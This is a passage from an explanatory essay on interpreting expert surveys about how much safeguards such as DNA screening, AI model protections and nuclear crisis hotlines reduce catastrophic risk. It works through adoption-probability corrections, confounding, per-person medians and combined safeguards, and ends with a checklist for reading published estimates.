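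AI companies had added safeguards too. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons by a factor of 2.53 in Anthropic's own trials in May 2025, and the company activated stricter protections known as AI Safety Level 3. These safeguards can explain only part of the difference. The 1.5% forecast assumed that AI had passed the test but did not specify any safeguards, so it should already have accounted for the protections experts expected companies to add. Only unexpected protections would lower the risk further. The added safeguards also fell short of the full safeguards assumed in the first study's 0.4% forecast, because companies were still releasing open-weight models.

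Even with these allowances, the later panel's answers are some evidence that the 1.5% forecast was higher than what experts would come to believe once AI passed the test. The most likely cause, as suggested earlier, is that the original experts were allowing for broad AI progress and not only for the test. But the later panel may have been wrong instead, since people sometimes fail to revise a forecast when they should. Asking the original 46 experts again would do more to settle the matter than comparing two panels.

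If the original experts did overreact to imagined capabilities, their 1.25% estimate of the risk without safeguards was too high. Their estimate that safeguards would cut that risk by 0.85 percentage points would then also be too large, even if they were right about the proportional reduction.

### Supposing something and learning it

Psychologists and economists have tested in simpler settings whether people judge evidence the same way when they imagine it as when they see it. In theory they should, because a perfectly rational forecaster's estimate given an imagined event is the estimate she would hold after learning only that the event had happened.

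Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked Princeton students how likely it was that Bill Clinton had won, or lost, particular swing states in 1992. One group watched the experimenter look up his result in another state, a second group only supposed that result, and a third heard nothing about it. When the result and the question were both about winning or both about losing, the students who had learned the result gave an average probability of 64%. Those who supposed it gave 53%, close to the 51% from students with no information. The learners' average Brier score was 0.18, better than the supposers' 0.25, which is the score for always answering 50%. The supposers were also less accurate in two experiments with decks of cards, where the right probability was known. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a failure of imagination explains the difference. Each group had only 20 students.

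Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, ran a larger online version with coloured balls and two bags. Participants guessed which bag a ball had come from, either after seeing its colour or while imagining one. Those who imagined a single colour read too little into the evidence, and their answers were more than 50% further from the correct probability than those of people who saw the ball. For those who considered both possible colours side by side, the error was only about a third larger. Most of the academic economists asked to predict the result expected that imagining the evidence would make no difference or would reduce the errors.

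Seeing both colours together removed the harm completely when the two were equally strong evidence, and had no effect when they were not. This matters for surveys that ask for the risk with and without a law side by side. If competent governments have an 80% chance of adopting a law and incompetent ones 20%, adoption and non-adoption are equally strong evidence about a government's competence. For a less popular law, with chances of 20% and 5%, adoption is four times as likely under a competent government, but non-adoption is only about 1.2 times as likely under an incompetent one. Side-by-side questions would therefore probably help least with the laws least likely to pass.

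These experiments suggest that conditional forecasts will tend to respond too weakly to the condition, but the virology forecasts, if anything, responded too strongly. One possible reason is that the biorisk study asked experts how their estimates would change under each of thirteen AI capabilities, and the repeated question may have led them to assume that their estimates should change. The students and the people guessing about balls had less reason to assume this.

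Under-reaction would reduce one source of error. A forecaster who infers little about a government from its passing a law will give an answer closer to the law's effect. But if she also fails to imagine what the law would do to attackers, she will understate that effect. An experiment on bags of balls can't distinguish these two kinds of under-reaction, because it involves no causal effects.

Real information doesn't always change people's forecasts either. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, doctoral students, faculty members and policy practitioners predicted the effects of a trial. The researchers told a random selection of them that a pilot experiment had found no effect. The forecasters were too optimistic, and news of the pilot didn't change that. Self-described experts in the area were the most resistant to this news. This makes it more plausible that the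 later biorisk panel had simply been slow to react when AI passed the virology test.

### Forecasting effects that trials have measured

Researchers can test whether people can forecast causal effects by asking them to predict the results of trials and comparing the predictions with the actual results. In *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a researcher seeking money on the charitable funding site Manifund distinguishes "state" forecasts, about what the world will look like, from "impact" forecasts, about the difference an action would make. Superforecasters earned their reputation on state forecasts. After the study, the researcher reported on Manifund that skilled forecasters had also predicted the short-run and long-run effects of trials better than academics did, and that both groups clearly beat members of the public.

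The broadest record comes from a website where researchers collect predictions of their own results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted there between 2020 and 2024, of which 66 had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in the specific field didn't help, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. Giving extra weight to the most confident biosecurity experts might therefore make a panel's median less accurate.

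*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) reports five studies in which 640 behavioural scientists predicted experimental results no better, and often worse, than simple rules such as assuming that an intervention has no effect. The scientists too overestimated how well interventions work.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose three interventions have true effects of 1, 2 and 3 points, and a scientist forecasts 2.5, 5 and 7.5. Her forecasts rank the interventions correctly and correlate perfectly with the true effects, but each of her errors is one and a half times as large as it would be if she had forecast no effect. A legislator could use her forecasts to choose between three safeguards, but would be misled about how much risk each one removes.

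Ranking policies by their effects is also hard. In *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*, Otis collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts about seven large randomised experiments. Only 65% of individual experts could tell which of two policies had the larger effect, compared with 50% by chance. Combining forecasts should help a good deal. If every expert had a 65% chance of being right and their errors were independent, the majority of 25 experts would be right about 94% of the time. The gain will be smaller for experts who have read the same papers, because their errors are less independent.

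AI models now do better than these simple rules. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered before their studies and compared the models' forecasts with results that came out after their training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome. Its average squared error was 0.021, against 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The ranges that models rated 80% likely to contain the result did so about 80% of the time, and they were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

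The models still slightly exaggerated the differences between effects. When one of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts was larger than another by 0.10, the reported effect was larger by only about 0.086. Forecasts were more accurate for studies with longer plans, which is some reason to include a safeguard's details in the question. Because a model might have seen the results in its training data, Vivalt looked closely at papers it predicted almost perfectly and tested whether dropping papers changed the findings.

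### From trials to rare attacks

An error of 0.053 standard deviations would be large for a rare event such as an epidemic. If the event has a 1% chance, one standard deviation is about 10 percentage points, so the error would be about half a point. A law that cuts the risk from 1% to 0.8% has an effect of only 0.02 standard deviations, so a forecaster with that error would typically be further off than someone who predicted that the law would do nothing. Nobody knows whether models or people would make errors of that size on rare events, because the studies that show their skill mostly cover outcomes that vary a good deal from person to person.

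Forecasters probably overestimate the effects of safeguards too. In these studies, they judged interventions that somebody thought worth testing, and safeguards are chosen for surveys in the same way. So the 68% reduction in the biorisk study is more likely to be too high than too low. It would still be wrong to shrink it by a factor taken from economics, because attackers look for ways around a safeguard, which participants in a savings scheme or training course rarely do, and forecasters may underrate a measure that stops an attack at several points.

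Simulations can test whether forecasters understand the causal question, which trials can't do. IARPA, whose tournament produced the first superforecasters, later ran *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, a programme to develop and evaluate methods of forecasting what would have happened if circumstances had been different. Since nobody can re-run history, IARPA had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations, which can be re-run with one thing changed.

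A researcher could simulate the 10,000 countries, making competent governments more likely to adopt screening, and let forecasters watch many of the countries. She would know both the plain conditional answers and the causal ones. She could give half the forecasters the snowstorm wording and the other half a plain conditional question, then check whether each group's forecasts were closer to the plain answers or the causal ones. This would test the wording, but good results wouldn't show that the forecasters understand real attackers, whose behaviour nobody has programmed.

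Trials that test safeguards directly would come closer to measuring how safeguards change risk. Everyone in the AI group of the Active Site trial used models without safety classifiers. A future trial could add a group whose models have them, and forecasters could predict the difference between the two groups' results and learn the answer within months. According to the METR post, the original trial cost $1.9 million and most of the costs are fixed, so testing another model is straightforward once the participants are in place.

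Such a trial can measure a safeguard only if AI helps people when the safeguard is absent. In mid-2025 the models didn't measurably raise the share of novices who completed all three tasks, so on that measure the classifiers would have had nothing to prevent. And if only 5% of people with unprotected models succeed, detecting a safeguard that halves this rate would take roughly 900 people in each group. The individual tasks are a better place to start. In growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group, and a few hundred people could detect a difference of that size.

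## Turning the answers into an estimate of risk removed

A legislator who votes next month can't wait for a laboratory trial of a safeguard, so she has to use survey answers. The obvious method, subtracting one published median from another, usually gives the wrong figure. Arithmetic can correct some of the errors and put rough limits on the size of others.

### The risk without the safeguard

The biorisk study's 68% cut, from 1.25% to 0.4%, is right only if the experts pictured no safeguards when they gave the 1.25%. If they allowed for some chance that governments would adopt the safeguards anyway, 68% is too low. An adoption probability, *q*, gives the correction:

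risk without the safeguard = (overall risk − *q* × risk with it) ÷ (1 − *q*)

If *q* is 50%, the risk without the safeguards is (1.25% − 0.2%) ÷ 0.5, or 2.1%. The safeguards then cut the risk by 81%, to 0.4%. This reduction of 1.7 percentage points is twice the published difference.

| Chance of adoption | Risk without the safeguards | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.34% | 70% |
| 25% | 1.53% | 74% |
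| 50% | 2.10% | 81% |
| 75% | 3.80% | 89% |
| 90% | 8.90% | 96% |

The lower rows are less realistic for this study because the package includes a ban on publishing the weights of leading models. The correction hardly matters at a 10% chance of adoption, but at 90% it matters a great deal and is very unreliable, since an error of 0.1 points in the overall forecast changes the estimated risk without the safeguards by a full point.

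The formula treats the answers as ordinary conditional forecasts, so the 2.1% is the risk in worlds where governments decline to adopt the safeguard, for whatever reason, and the 81% still includes any confounding. The formula holds for causal answers only when the safeguard's effect in percentage points is unrelated to the chance of adoption. If that is true in the nuclear survey, the 25% cut in risk from a crisis communications network becomes 28%, because the median expert gave the network a 15% chance of adoption. Researchers don't need the formula if they ask directly for the risk without new safeguards, as Saeri and colleagues did.

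### Each person's change before the median

For the nuclear survey, multiplying the experts' median risk of 5% by their median cut of 25% from the crisis network gave 1.25 percentage points. But Williams and colleagues also calculated how many points each expert's own answers implied, and the median of those changes was 0.85. The gap is wider for the less popular policies:

| Policy | Median risk × median cut | Median of the experts' own changes |
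|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 1.25 points | 0.85 points |
| Failsafe reviews | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| AI risk assessment | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ending sole launch authority | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Test-ban treaty | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Fissile material treaty | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| All six together | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The median answers to different questions can come from different people, as in the example of the three invented experts for the biorisk study. In the nuclear survey, 42% of experts thought the fissile material treaty would not affect the risk, so the median estimate of its effect was only just above zero. Multiplying the medians of the separate questions gives a figure 45 times as large.

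Even the correct median leaves out most of the disagreement among the experts. For the crisis network, the middle half of their estimated changes in risk ran from 0.02 to 4.4 percentage points, a more than two-hundredfold difference. The relative cuts varied much less, from 10% to 51%, so most of that difference comes from disagreement about how likely nuclear war is in the first place.

Using means would avoid the problem, because the difference between two means always equals the mean of the individual differences. A government that wants to know expected deaths may well prefer a mean, but a few experts with very high answers can largely determine it. The best solution is for researchers to publish every participant's answers, with names removed, so that readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

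### Several safeguards together

A government considering six policies might multiply their relative risks to find out what all six would do. For the nuclear experts' medians this gives

0.75 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.91 = 0.35

or a cut of 65%. When Williams and colleagues asked about all six together, the median expert expected a cut of only 50%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.64, a cut of 36%, but their median answer for the whole package was 0.58, a cut of 42%. So multiplying overstated the package's effect for one group and understated it for the other.

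Suppose 100 attackers would succeed without safeguards, and protections on AI models or DNA screening would each stop 50 of them alone. If the two measures work independently, 25 attackers get through, which is the result of multiplying (100 × 0.5 × 0.5). If both stop the same 50 people, the second measure adds nothing and 50 get through. The experts' answers lean towards this kind of overlap. For example, a hotline and a failsafe review might both prevent the same war over a false alarm.

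If the two measures stop different people, nobody gets through, and adding the cuts gives the right total. The superforecasters' six cuts add up to 43%, almost exactly the 42% they gave for the package, so they may have thought of each policy as closing a separate route to war. Safeguards could also strengthen each other. Righetti describes a worry that future AI could help people disguise orders for dangerous DNA. If that happened, protecting the models would also help screening catch more.

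This evidence is only suggestive, because each median may come from a different person, and the product of the six medians may not match anyone's view. Only 37 superforecasters answered, and the middle half of their answers for the package ranged from 0.25 to 0.76. Researchers could test this more directly by multiplying each participant's six answers and comparing the product with that participant's answer for the package.

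For a legislator, the useful figure is how much a safeguard would reduce the risk that remains with existing safeguards in force. Suppose DNA screening and protections on AI models would each halve the risk alone, and both together would cut it by 68%. If companies already protect their models, adding screening lowers the risk from 50% to 32% of its original level, which is a 36% reduction rather than the 50% that screening would achieve alone.

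### The chance of adoption

A donor or campaigner doesn't choose whether a safeguard exists, only how hard to push for it. The median nuclear expert thought that $500 million would raise the crisis network's chance from 15% to 25%. Multiplying that rise by the cut of 0.85 points gives what the money buys:

0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085 percentage points

The same calculation for failsafe reviews, whose chance of adoption would rise from 15% to 30%, gives 0.075 points. If governments adopted both, the network would remove 70% more risk than the reviews, but spending the money on the network is only slightly better. The superforecasters put the network's chance of adoption at 10% without the money and 18% with it, and the risk it would remove if adopted at 0.1 points. By their estimates, the money would remove 0.008 points of risk, a tenth of the experts' figure.

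Two refinements move the 0.085-point estimate in opposite directions. The 0.85 points are the fall from an overall forecast that already allows for a 15% chance of adoption. By the earlier formula, the fall from a world without the network is 1.0 point, which raises the estimated benefit of the money to 0.1 points. Williams and colleagues also calculated the factor by which each expert thought the money would raise the chance of adoption. The median factor was 1.4, which takes the chance from 15% to only 21% and lowers the original estimate to about 0.05 points.

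A catastrophe in this survey kills at least 10 million people, so a reduction of 0.085 percentage points would mean at least 8,500 fewer expected deaths, at a cost of about $59,000 each. However, Williams and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness. They counted every war above 10 million deaths as the same event, but the few wars that would kill far more people probably account for much of the benefit.

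### A range instead of one figure

Since nobody can measure the confounding in a plain conditional answer, a researcher should state how much she is allowing for and show what happens if the allowance is wrong. The rule from the example of the 10,000 countries, run backwards, does this. For the biorisk study, with a 50% chance of adoption, the apparent relative risk is 0.4 ÷ 2.1, or 0.19, and dividing it by 0.8, for example, allows for adopting worlds that would have been 20% safer anyway:

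| Assumption about worlds that adopt the safeguards | Cut due to the safeguards |
|---|---|
| No different from the others | 81% |
| Would have been 20% safer anyway | 76% |
| Would have been 40% safer anyway | 68% |
| Would have been 60% safer anyway | 52% |
| Would have been 50% more dangerous | 87% |

In the middle row the two corrections cancel out and give the published 68%. The estimated cut in risk stays above half even if the worlds that adopt the safeguards would have been far safer without them, so confounding alone is unlikely to explain the whole cut. It could do so for a weaker safeguard, since an apparent cut of 20% disappears if adopting worlds would have been 20% safer anyway. If the researcher asked each forecaster both the plain and the causal question, she can take the allowance for confounding from their answers instead of choosing one herself.

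The range should also include the median answer of the forecasters who like the safeguard least. They have no motive to exaggerate its effect, so a legislator can treat their answer as a cautious estimate, though their dislike may lead them to understate the effect. The biorisk study lacks this figure because the Forecasting Research Institute did not report the forecasters' preferences about the safeguards. A reader could instead use the quarter of the panel who expect the safeguard to do least, but some people who doubt that a safeguard will do much still want it.

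Suppose that the opponents on a panel expect a safeguard to cut the risk by 35%. Whether that justifies the safeguard depends on its cost. Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, following the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. At that value, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people costs $875 billion, and cutting the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $875 million a year. If the yearly risk is 1.25%, the opponents' 35% cut is worth $3.8 billion a year, so a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year is worthwhile even by their estimate. If the risk is the 0.3% baseline, the cut is worth $0.9 billion a year, slightly less than the safeguard costs.

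The assumed size of the epidemic matters even more. Righetti expects an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people to kill about 2.5 million on average, 25 times the number used above. With that figure, the law passes easily in both cases. A safeguard that cuts the risk by 81% is only a little over twice as valuable as one that cuts it by 35%, so a researcher with limited time might do better to ask forecasters how deadly the epidemic would be.

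### Comparison with a model built from steps

In Righetti's model, AI raises the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. The model covers three groups: biologists with doctorates and laboratory training, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else. For each group, Righetti multiplies the number of people who could afford the equipment by the share who could make a virus, the share of those who could also get the materials and avoid being caught, and the share who would try in a given year. The last step is to multiply by the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, about 20%.

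In Righetti's AI scenario, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only 7-fold. Most of the newly capable people are in the two less skilled groups, whose members Righetti thinks are much less likely to try than biologists are. Multiplying Righetti's central values shows how the likely attackers change:

| Group | Share of attacks today | Share with AI's help |
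|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 74% | 21% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 19% | 60% |
| Everyone else | 6% | 18% |

This matters for screening, which Righetti thinks biologists are better able to get past because they can give plausible reasons for an order. Suppose a screening law halves the other two groups' success rate at getting materials and avoiding capture but has no effect on biologists. With Righetti's central values, the law would cut today's risk by 13%, or 0.02 points, and the risk in the AI scenario by 39%, or 0.45 points. A forecaster who answers a single question about the law may have this shift in mind, but readers can't tell from her answer.

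The steps also show where experts disagree. In the biorisk study, the median expert estimated that only 10% of science graduates could obtain the DNA for a dangerous influenza strain, even with no mandatory screening. A large cluster of experts gave far higher figures, and some of them cited private tests of DNA suppliers. Evidence from those tests would narrow the disagreement about screening more than another survey about epidemics would.

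Righetti's model covers only individuals and groups of up to five people, so it leaves out any protection that screening offers against larger groups. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing risks from advanced AI, points out more generally that a mitigation presupposes a catastrophe someone has already imagined, with at least one pivotal moment when someone can act. General preparedness, such as a well-run public health agency, is hard to fit into this framework, though a forecaster can allow for it.

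Righetti accounts for willingness to attack by assuming that twice as many graduates and others would try if AI made success more likely. Without that assumption, the risk in the model would rise about fourfold instead of sevenfold. A safeguard that made attempts look hopeless would lead fewer people to try, and anyone using the model to assess screening would have to add this effect.

The two methods agree in one case, which is encouraging. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters would double their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak if a repeat of the laboratory trial showed that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. In Righetti's model, the risk also doubles when the two less skilled groups become five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and nothing else changes. The match may be luck, because the forecasters were also considering outbreaks that Righetti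 excludes. But it suggests the forecasters had not assumed that more people would try.

If a model calculates the risk with and without the law from the same draw of values for the other steps, most of the uncertainty about the risk cancels out of the comparison. For example, a law that halved every group's chance of success would halve the risk in every draw. This is like calculating each person's change before taking the median. A researcher who compares two separate ranges instead will wrongly conclude that the law's effect is too small to detect, because the ranges are so wide. Righetti's 90% range for the risk with AI's help, 0.15% to 13%, is far wider than the effect of any law.

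### A checklist for published estimates

1. Find out what the researchers compared the safeguard with. If it was an overall forecast, look for the chance of adoption and work out the risk without the safeguard.
2. Read the exact question. Unless it told forecasters to ignore what adoption would reveal, assume that the answer includes some confounding, which could make the effect look too large or too small.
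3. Check whether the researchers calculated each person's change before taking the median.
4. Look for the cut both in per cent and in percentage points, and for the spread of answers as well as the middle one.
5. If the figure is for a package, don't credit any one measure with it. If someone built the package's figure by multiplying or adding separate answers, treat it as a guess.
6. See whether the forecasters who dislike the safeguard also expect it to reduce the risk.
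7. Ask which step towards the harm the safeguard would block, and for which attackers. If nobody can say, give the estimate less weight.
8. Halve the estimated cut. If the decision stays the same, the remaining doubts about the number don't matter much.
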